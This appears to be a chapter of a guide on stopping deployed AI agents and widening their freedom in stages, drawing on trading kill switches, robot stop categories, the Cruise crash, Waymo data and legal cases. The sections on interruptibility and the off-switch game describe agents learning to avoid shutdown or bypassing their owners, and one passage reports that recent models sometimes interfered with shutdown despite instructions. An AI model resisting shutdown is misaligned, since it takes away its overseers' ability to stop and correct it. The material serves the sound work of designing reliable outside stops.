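A supervisor who notices a bad action in time still needs a reliable way to stop the agent. The stop signal has to reach the agent or the system that runs it, and one of them has to act on it. The system then has to cancel or finish any action already under way and reach a safe state. This should work even if the agent doesn't cooperate, although cooperation helps.

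| Domain | What can obey if the agent doesn't | What is still under way | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | The firm's order software, its broker or the exchange | Orders that nobody has filled | No open orders, and a position the firm can afford to hold |
| Robots and vehicles | A separate safety controller | Momentum, or an object in the gripper | Standing still, with nobody trapped or in danger |
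| Voice calls | The server that carries the call | Sound waiting to play, and tool calls | Silence, and a caller who knows what has and hasn't happened |
| Negotiation | The email or signing system | Offers the other side can still accept | Every offer withdrawn or expired |

Each step in stopping an agent takes time. Suppose a trading agent sends four $10,000 orders a second. If the stop signal takes one second to arrive and the software takes half a second to respond, the agent sends another $60,000 of orders. Any unfilled orders can still fill until the exchange processes the cancellations.

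### Trading kill switches

Traders call an emergency stop a kill switch. FIA's *Order Handling Risk Management Recommendations for Executing Brokers* (2012), guidance from a futures industry association, describes one that disables a platform's ability to trade and cancels all its unexecuted orders. Under *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, so it can stop one agent without stopping the others.

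According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a firm must be able to withdraw all its orders or any subset with a single decision, though it doesn't need a single button for everything. For example, CQG's *Emergency Controls*, the manual for a commercial trading platform, describes how users can cancel orders by account, trader, contract or algorithm. The platform then asks for confirmation, which guards against cancelling the wrong orders but makes stopping slower.

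The software should block new orders before it cancels the old ones, because the agent might otherwise respond to the cancellations by sending the orders again.

A kill switch also leaves completed trades in place. Suppose an agent is buying $1 million of one oil company's shares and betting $1 million against another's, to protect the firm from a general fall in oil shares. If someone stops the agent after it has finished buying but has placed only $300,000 of the opposing bet, $700,000 remains unprotected. A 3% fall in both shares then costs the firm $21,000. Knight Capital still had billions of dollars of unwanted positions after its software stopped. A firm therefore needs a plan for handling the positions a stopped agent leaves behind, and someone with the authority to carry it out.

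Brokers and exchanges have their own switches. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires brokers that give clients direct access to a market to be able to block or cancel those clients' orders automatically. The Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders at the member's request when the member can't delete them itself. FIA recommends "cancel on disconnect", which removes a trader's waiting orders when its connection drops. This works even if the agent has crashed, but it can also remove an order meant to limit a loss.

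When an outside company supplies the algorithm, ESMA expects the trading firm to be able to suspend it without that company's consent. For an agent that runs on an AI company's servers, this means putting the kill switch in the trading firm's own order software. ESMA also lists a change to the kill switch's logic as a reason to consider retesting.

### Halting a whole market

Exchanges can halt trading for everyone at once. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the main futures contract on American shares fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by two American regulators, describes how an automatic rule then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. The price stabilised when trading resumed and recovered soon afterwards.

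A pause that short is mostly useful to programs. The pause also covered only the futures contract, and some individual shares went on to trade for as little as a cent. It may have helped the recovery, but a single case can't show what would have happened without it.

China's experience was much worse. From January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the index reached the 7% threshold within about seven minutes after the first halt ended. On 7 January, the market closed after about 14 minutes of trading, and the regulator suspended the scheme that evening. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency. But because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to do it quickly, before the market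 closed.

Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024) analyse this "magnet effect" in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model of optimistic and pessimistic investors, optimists who have borrowed to buy shares can't reduce their holdings during a halt, so they want to do so beforehand. As the price nears the threshold, it becomes more volatile, trading increases and the halt becomes more likely. The paper finds supporting evidence in American market data and concludes that halts can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of the trading is sensible sharing of risk and how much is irrational speculation.

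The design of a trading halt seems to matter a great deal. Traders in China could watch the index approach the 5% threshold, while the American pause in 2010 depended on orders waiting in the exchange's system, which would have been harder to predict. Current American rules halt the whole market after falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020, the market reached the 7% threshold on four days but never reached 13%.

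A deployer should assume that a trading halt may come just when the firm wants to sell, so its kill-switch plan has to cover a position that nobody can close for 15 minutes or until the next day. The firm's own limits might also produce a small magnet effect. An agent told that it will lose its trading rights after a $5,000 loss may rush its decisions once it has lost $4,800, which is a reason to leave that figure out of its instructions.

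### Stop categories for machines

Engineers can't simply cancel a movement. The standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three ways to stop:

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power immediately | An arm's motors go dead and its brakes clamp |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then loses power | A saw's motor slows the blade before switching off |
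| 2 | The machine brakes under power and keeps it | An arm pauses and holds its position |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 0 depends on the fewest parts, so it works even when the control software is faulty, but it isn't always the quickest way to stop. A saw blade without a mechanical brake takes longer to stop if the power is cut than if the motor slows it down. Category 2 suits an ordinary pause, but it leaves the power on, so the machine can move again if its software fails.

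A walking robot may fall when it loses power, but a category 1 stop gives it time to crouch or sit down first. A simple, trusted Simplex-style controller could carry out that movement, but no controller can if the fault is in the sensors or motors the robot uses to balance. The deployer therefore also needs to keep people farther away than the robot could reach in a fall, or support it from above.

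Releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine. Someone has to give a separate command to restart it, ideally after checking that nobody is in the way.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise in the next lane. The taxi hit her too, braked to a stop, then drove on with her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigations that Cruise commissioned.

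| Seconds after the taxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software wrongly registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote workers connect to the taxi's cameras and microphones |
| 5.8 | The software detects that a wheel is slipping and starts to slow the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

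The taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It might have gone as far as 100 feet if her body had not made the wheel slip. She survived with severe injuries.

The software was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite its name, this industry term means only a stable stop that should reduce the risk of a crash. Pulling over is often sensible for a car that has broken down in traffic, but here the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was, according to findings by the engineering firm Exponent reported in Carrier Management (2024). A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the fallback relied on the same perception that had just failed.

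The taxi stood still for only a twentieth of a second, so nobody could have intervened. One remote worker saw the car "already pulling over", according to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. If the taxi had waited even ten seconds, that worker would probably have had time to see that it had hit someone and tell it to stay put.

Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged the design. Krisher (2023) reports that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to install software that keeps them stationary in similar cases. Staying still can also cause harm, as when Waymo cars blocked ambulances, but the software can easily distinguish the two situations if it treats any collision as a special case. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car shouldn't move until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including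 anyone under the car.

### "Stop" and "mm-hmm"

On a phone call, the caller is often the first to notice a mistake, and the natural way to stop the agent is to talk over it. But callers also say "mm-hmm" to show that they are following, cough, or speak to someone else in the room. The agent has to stop for a real interruption and keep talking through these other sounds.

*τ-Voice* also measured this under its realistic conditions:

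| Measure | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered when the caller had finished speaking | 81% | 100% | 91% |
| Stopped within two seconds of an interruption | 56% | 100% | 75% |
| Time taken to stop | 0.86 s | 0.42 s | 1.15 s |
| Kept talking through "mm-hmm" | 85% | 2% | 93% |
| Ignored coughs and similar sounds | 34% | 5% | 58% |
| Ignored speech meant for someone else | 45% | 10% | 21% |

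The benchmark averages the first two rows into a responsiveness score of 69% for Google, 100% for OpenAI and 83% for xAI. The last three rows give selectivity scores of 54%, 6% and 57%, in the same order. OpenAI's agent scored 100% on responsiveness by stopping for almost everything. None of the three could reliably tell an interruption from other sounds.

Two seconds is also a generous limit, because an agent speaking 15 characters a second can say all of "Yes, you'll get a full refund" before it has to stop. An agent also needs to respond after it stops talking. In one test call, the customer interrupted to answer a question, and Google's agent stopped talking but then said nothing for five seconds.

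These models date from late 2025 and early 2026. Developers can also add a separate detector, such as the one described in LiveKit's *Solving unwanted interruptions with Adaptive Interruption Handling*. The detector analyses the caller's pitch, rhythm and volume, and typically needs 216 milliseconds of sound. LiveKit reports that after half a second of overlapping speech, it caught every real interruption in the company's test, and 86% of the interruptions it flagged were real. LiveKit sells the product and doesn't give the size of the test, so a deployer should check these results on its own calls.

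The shop's refund agent should pause readily, because a brief unnecessary pause, like a monitor's false alarm, does little harm compared with a false promise or an unwanted payment.

A caller who says "stop" to a voice agent may want it to stop issuing a refund as well as stop talking. Silencing the agent doesn't stop the refund, so the software also has to cancel any tool call it is still holding, and the agent has to tell the caller about any that have already gone through. A phone key that always transfers the call to a person would let callers stop the agent without relying on speech recognition.

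Stopping a negotiating agent leaves a similar problem, because its offers can remain open after it stops. Suppose it has offered five sellers 85 for a machine when the buyer needs only one. If the buyer switches it off and does nothing else, all five sellers may accept. In common-law countries, a withdrawal generally takes effect only when the other side learns of it, so the buyer has to contact all five. The agent is much easier to stop if its offers expire within hours or depend on a manager's approval.

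### Agents that don't learn to avoid the button

The agent discussed so far has had no preference about being stopped. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains why an agent might acquire one. An agent that pursues a goal, and understands that it can't achieve the goal once it is off, will by default resist being switched off, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, states a narrower requirement, that interrupting a learning agent must not teach it to avoid future interruptions.

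Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, illustrate the problem with a warehouse robot. It earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside, so its owner wants it to fetch. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in. These interruptions, meant only to protect the robot, lower the average reward for fetching to 0.5, ignoring the time each job takes, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

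"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour that doesn't count as part of the task. An agent is safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. It then has no reason to avoid interruptions or to seek them.

Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Suppose a step earns 1 and leads to a situation where the best next action is worth 10, but a person forces the robot to stand still, which is worth 0. The robot values rewards one step later at 90%. Two standard learning methods then draw different conclusions about the step:

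- Q-learning counts the best available next action: 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.
- Sarsa counts the action the robot actually took: 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.

The robot therefore learns to avoid places where people interrupt it if it is trained with Sarsa, but not if it is trained with Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

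Those conditions are demanding. The designers must have given the agent the correct reward, and the agent must keep trying every action in every situation indefinitely. Even then, the guarantee holds only in the long run. The button may also have to fail some of the time at first, to leave room for exploration, and become fully reliable only in the limit. That would be unacceptable on a robot near people. Developers usually train language-model agents by other methods, so the proof doesn't automatically apply to them.

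### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask in *The Off-Switch Game* when an agent has an incentive to leave its off switch working. Their robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off. Its goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

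Suppose an agent is considering a trade. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the trade is worth $10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it would cost the owner $10. The owner knows which is true.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = $2 |
| Switch itself off | $0 |
| Propose the trade and wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = $6 |

Waiting is best because the owner blocks the trade only when it is bad. The agent's uncertainty gives it a reason to keep the switch working.

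The result weakens if the owner makes mistakes. Let q be the agent's confidence that the trade is good and p the chance that the owner judges it correctly. In this example, waiting is worth 10(p − q) dollars more than acting, so the agent should wait only if p is greater than q. An agent that is 95% confident would bypass an owner who is right 90% of the time, even if its confidence is misplaced. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and calls the original paper's assumptions about both typically unrealistic.

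Critics raise a related problem called fully updated deference. An agent that has learned everything it can about its owner's wishes has no uncertainty left, so it has no reason to defer to them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows that a programmer's error in describing what the human might want can also remove the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that when the agent knows things the human doesn't, avoiding shutdown may be its best choice even if the human is perfectly rational.

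In a live task, waiting also has a cost. If the delay costs the owner more than $4, the agent in the example does better by acting at once. When there is no time to wait, the agent can't propose the action first, so the argument for deferring to the human no longer applies.

### Putting the stop outside the agent

In recent tests, models have usually accepted shutdown, but some have interfered with it to finish a task, occasionally even after being explicitly told to allow it. Neither the theory nor these results justify a stop that works only if the agent agrees. The deployer can also ask the agent to stop, since a cooperative agent can first finish a sentence or put down a load, but a stop that works from outside the agent has to take over if the agent doesn't respond within a set time.

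For a phone agent, the outside stop can be a server that cuts the agent's audio and transfers the caller to a person. For a trading agent, it can be the order software, backed up by the broker or the exchange. A robot needs a safety controller with its own wiring, and a negotiating agent needs an email account that someone else can lock. The agent should not be able to disable any of these stops.

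The deployer also has to consider what happens if the stop signal can't get through. Commonly, the controller expects a regular "all clear" message and begins a stop when the messages cease. This suits a robot arm, but a car on a motorway has to reach a safe place before it stops.

An agent may have more than one route for acting. It may have started other agents, scheduled a payment for the next morning, or received a temporary access code that stays valid for an hour after someone closes its account. The deployer should list these routes and check that stopping the agent closes all of them.

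The stop should be tested while the agent is busy, with orders waiting, a tool call in progress or a load in the gripper. Each test should measure the time from the button press until the system reaches its safe state, and the slowest time should be used to calculate exposure.

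## Widening the agent's freedom in stages and repairing mistakes

A deployer who knows how quickly the agent stops can let it act for real, at first on a small scale. A phone agent might take 20 calls a day about small orders while an employee listens. If it does well, the deployer gives it more calls, larger amounts and harder conditions. The deployer should write the rules for expanding and reducing the agent's freedom before the first call, because a firm will be tempted to excuse a bad week once it has paid for the agent and announced it.

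### Published models of a staged start

The EU's trading rules make a cautious start compulsory. Before a firm deploys a trading algorithm, Article 8 of the European Commission's regulation requires it to set limits on

- the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades
- the price, value and number of its orders
- its positions
- the number of trading venues that receive its orders.

In the preamble, the European Commission also asks for closer monitoring at launch, even if the algorithm has already worked on another exchange. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the launch and every substantial update. The regulation contains no figures for the limits and no rule on when a firm may raise them, so each firm has to decide both.

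Waymo expands its robotaxi service city by city. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes how the company compares its software's driving in a new city with a proven baseline, adjusts the software for local differences if necessary, and validates it on the road and in simulation. The cars then drive without a person behind the wheel. In July 2026, Waymo planned to carry only employees at first in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. By September it was inviting members of the public in three of those cities, a few at a time, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026). When Waymo adopted a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, it put a specialist back on board.

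These announcements don't specify what results allow a city to move to the next step, but California's rules set minimum mileages. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the maker of an ordinary-sized driverless vehicle must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to operate commercially. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. The state can scale back a company's operations by restricting its fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions.

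### What a clean record proves

The 3/n rule for simulated calls applies to live ones too. If an agent fails in a fraction p of its calls, the chance of n independent calls without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible failure rate is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 clean calls, the deployer can say only that the agent fails in fewer than about 1% of calls. Showing that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean calls. A similar calculation works when there are some failures:

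| Failures found | Upper limit on the failure rate | Calls needed to show less than 1% | Calls needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 105,000 |

Only calls that someone has checked count towards n. If staff review one call in ten, 3,000 calls provide only as much evidence as 300 checked calls. The deployer also can't restart the count after each failure without fixing anything, because an agent that fails in 1% of calls will produce a run of 300 clean ones by luck after about 1,940 calls on average.

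In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driving. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the fleet was modestly safer than human drivers would take billions of miles.

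California is the only state that requires a specific number of test miles despite such research, according to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car has an 83% chance of completing the required 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A car ten times as dangerous would still have a 15% chance. The requirement can therefore expose a very unsafe system, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

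### Near misses and severity

Near misses provide evidence sooner than harm does because they are more common. Suppose a phone agent takes 2,000 calls a day. In 1% of calls, a monitor stops a false statement before the caller hears it, and 1 call in 10,000 does real harm. If an update doubles both rates, near misses rise from 20 to 40 a day, which would almost never happen by chance. Harmful calls rise from one to two every five days, and it could take more than a month to distinguish that from chance.

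This works only if near misses and harm have the same causes. An update might remove many small errors about delivery dates while the agent still occasionally gives dangerous advice. The deployer should therefore grade each incident by the harm it did and could easily have done, and check that the serious ones are also becoming rarer.

California collects both kinds of evidence. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires applicants to report braking events as well as collisions.

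### The robotaxi safety record

The largest published record of a live AI system's safety comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
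| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the federal road safety regulator, whoever was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. They cover passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, and Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

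The result for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that the human rate would predict. If the human rate is exact, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The improvement also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%.

There are several reasons for caution:

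- Waymo has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and publishes no separate figure for them. It has covered nearly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their calculation requires that distance without a death.
- The comparison leaves out motorways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports criticism that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance.
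- The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them.
- The cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This can't explain the similar fall in airbag deployments.
- The cars can ask remote workers for help, so the record describes the whole service and not just the software.

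Insurance claims support the main result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports figures from a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the insurer Swiss Re led in collaboration with Waymo. In that study, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment.

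Waymo publishes its data, so outsiders can repeat the analysis, but they can't do this for every company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that calculating crash rates requires mileage data, which only some operators disclose. The paper instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't show how often the cars crash.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on these streets, but it doesn't apply to other companies. The number of crashes can also rise while the crash rate falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents across American operators fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles between 2024 and 2025, while mileage grew about 3.3 times. The total number of incidents therefore nearly doubled.

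### When the earlier count stops applying

A clean record, like a pass in simulation, covers only the version and conditions that produced it. If a deployer replaces the model after 30,000 clean calls, the new model starts without a record of its own. The old record is still useful if the change is small, but a change's effect on the agent's behaviour can't be predicted from its size.

Waymo's figures combine all the software versions it has used. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without one before Waymo could show that it was no worse than they are. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so it could collect that evidence within weeks, but only after releasing the version. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* therefore treats monitoring after release as a check on whether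 the car still meets the standards it was approved under.

California requires a self-driving car company to repeat part of its testing when it changes certain operating conditions. The company must update its safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles. Seven kinds of change trigger a permit modification, including a change to the days the cars operate, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

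Conditions can also change without any decision by the deployer. A shop's callers have different problems in the week after Christmas than in March. A company that supplies a model over the internet may update it, so the deployer should choose a fixed version if the company offers one.

### Finding and correcting mistakes

Repair starts with finding the people affected. If a phone agent has given one caller the wrong returns deadline, the shop needs searchable transcripts to find everyone else who heard it, so that it can call them back and honour the deadline they were given. It can't rely on complaints, because many people won't know that anything went wrong. The passenger in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* discovered the chatbot's error only because the airline refused his claim.

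The live log should contain the same details as the shadow-mode log. California requires driverless cars to have a recorder that stores sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. An agent that handles phone calls or trades needs a longer record, since people may discover its mistake weeks later.

Money for compensation has to be available too. California makes driverless car companies prove that they can pay damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. Insurers often price a new risk by combining the customer's own claims record with a broader average, and give the customer's record more weight as it grows. They have little relevant data on an agent that has a short record or has just moved into new conditions. The deployer should check that its insurance policy covers false statements and mistaken payments as well as accidents.

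### Cancelling a trade: Quoine v B2C2

Some exchanges have rules for cancelling trades at absurd prices. After the flash crash of May 2010, American exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from those just before. Without such a rule, cancelling a trade can break a contract, as it did in the Singapore Court of Appeal case *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its trading program, which then stopped placing orders for Ether. Over six days, the available offers ran low. The exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed Ether as at risk of not repaying it, and automatically bought Ether for them at the best price available.

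That price came from B2C2, another trading firm. Its program normally based its offers on other traders' orders, but its programmer had included a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether for when there were too few orders. The market price was about 0.04 Bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for 3,092 Bitcoin, roughly 250 times what the Ether was worth. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades.

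The court decided, by four judges to one, that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible", and nothing in the contract allowed Quoine to cancel trades on its own. A separate risk statement on its website mentioned cancelling trades at an "aberrant value", but that statement wasn't part of the contract.

Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known about it. No person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court considered what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept such a price, and whether he meant to exploit that mistake. The court found that he had mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something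 unexpected happened. The majority also held that the buyers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades.

This reasoning depends on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. A language-model agent may choose a price that no programmer considered. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind would matter then, a question the judgment doesn't settle.

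A deployer shouldn't count on a court to undo its agent's trades. It is safer to agree in advance on who may cancel a trade, how far its price must be from the market price, and how soon they must cancel it. A price collar on the forced purchases would have prevented the dispute.

### The American rule on errors

Most American states have adopted a uniform law on electronic transactions that includes a rule about errors. Under Arizona's version, the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a firm's automated system, such as ordering 11 kettles instead of one, can cancel the resulting transaction if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. They must report the error promptly and return or destroy what they received as the firm reasonably instructs, and they must not have used or benefited from it.

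A read-back therefore protects the shop as well as the caller. If the agent says "eleven kettles, is that right?" and waits for an answer, the caller has had a chance to correct the mistake and can't rely on this rule.

The rule doesn't help a firm whose own agent makes the mistake. If the agent offers a kettle for $8 instead of $80, the outcome depends on the contract and the general law of mistake. Two firms whose agents trade with each other can get some protection by agreeing on a procedure for detecting errors. If only one firm follows it, that firm can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught.

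### Harm that repair doesn't reach

| Mistake | Possible repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An unwanted trade | An opposite trade, or cancellation if the rules allow it | Losses of strangers who traded at the distorted price |
| A wrongly refused refund | Payment and an apology | Callers who gave up and whom nobody finds |
| A disclosed home address or price limit | A warning to the person affected | The other side still knows it |
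| Dangerous advice | An urgent call to correct it | Whatever the listener has already done |
| A serious injury | Treatment and compensation | The injury |

A deployer can accept a few wrong refunds as part of learning, because the people affected can get their money back. It can't treat injuries or disclosures the same way, so actions that could cause them should stay under hard limits or be left to people for longer, however well the agent handles everything else.

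### A rollout plan for the refund agent

Suppose the shop with the refund agent belongs to a chain that receives 20,000 calls a day about orders under $100. The agent has passed its simulations and done well in shadow mode. A call counts as harmful if the caller hears a false promise or dangerous advice, or if the agent discloses private information, requests a wrong payment, or makes one.

| Stage | Calls a day | Refunds without approval | Who checks the calls | Requirement for advancing | Failure rate this shows |
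|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | None | An employee listens live | 300 calls, none harmful | Below 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 200 | Up to $50 each and $1,000 a day | Staff listen to every recording | 3,000 calls, none harmful | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | Up to $100 each and $10,000 a day | A program checks every transcript | 70,000 calls, at most two found harmful | Below 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 20,000 | Up to $100 each and $100,000 a day | The same program, plus a sample by staff | | |

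The number of calls grows tenfold only after the plausible failure rate has fallen tenfold. If the earlier calls were a fair sample, the chain can therefore expect no more than about two harmful calls a day at the start of stages 2, 3 and 4. Without setbacks, the first three stages take 65 days.

In stage 1, a call also counts as harmful if the employee had to step in to prevent the harm, because that employee won't be there later. If the automatic speech check stops a false statement in time, the call counts only as a near miss, because the check stays in place.

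Stage 3 requires 70,000 calls because the program that checks transcripts misses some harmful ones. In this example, it found 90% of the harmful transcripts that staff had planted, so 70,000 calls count as about 63,000 fully checked ones. The chain could have shown the same failure rate with 30,000 fully checked calls and no failures. But an agent that harms 1 caller in 50,000 would pass that test only 55% of the time, compared with 87% for the longer test, which allows two failures.

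The chain also writes down when the agent has to retreat:

- After any harmful call in stage 1 or 2, the chain pauses the agent, fixes the cause and restarts that stage's count.
- A third harmful call in stage 3 sends it back to stage 2.
- In stage 4, eight harmful calls found in a week send it back to stage 3. An agent that harms 1 caller in 10,000 would trigger this in 93% of weeks, and one that harms 1 in 50,000 less than once in four years on average.
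- If near misses double in a day, the agent gets a tenth of its usual calls until staff know why.
- If it discloses a customer's address, or tells someone to open a kettle that is still plugged in, the chain stops it altogether until an investigation is complete.

A manager outside the customer-service department decides whether the agent has met these conditions. A new model starts at 200 calls a day while the old one handles the rest. For orders above $100, the agent starts at 20 calls a day, with an employee once again listening.

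If correcting a harmful call costs $80 on average, two such calls a day would cost about $58,000 a year. The chain budgets for that amount and insures itself against rarer, larger claims. It keeps transcripts for a year, so when staff find a false promise, they can look for every other caller who heard it.
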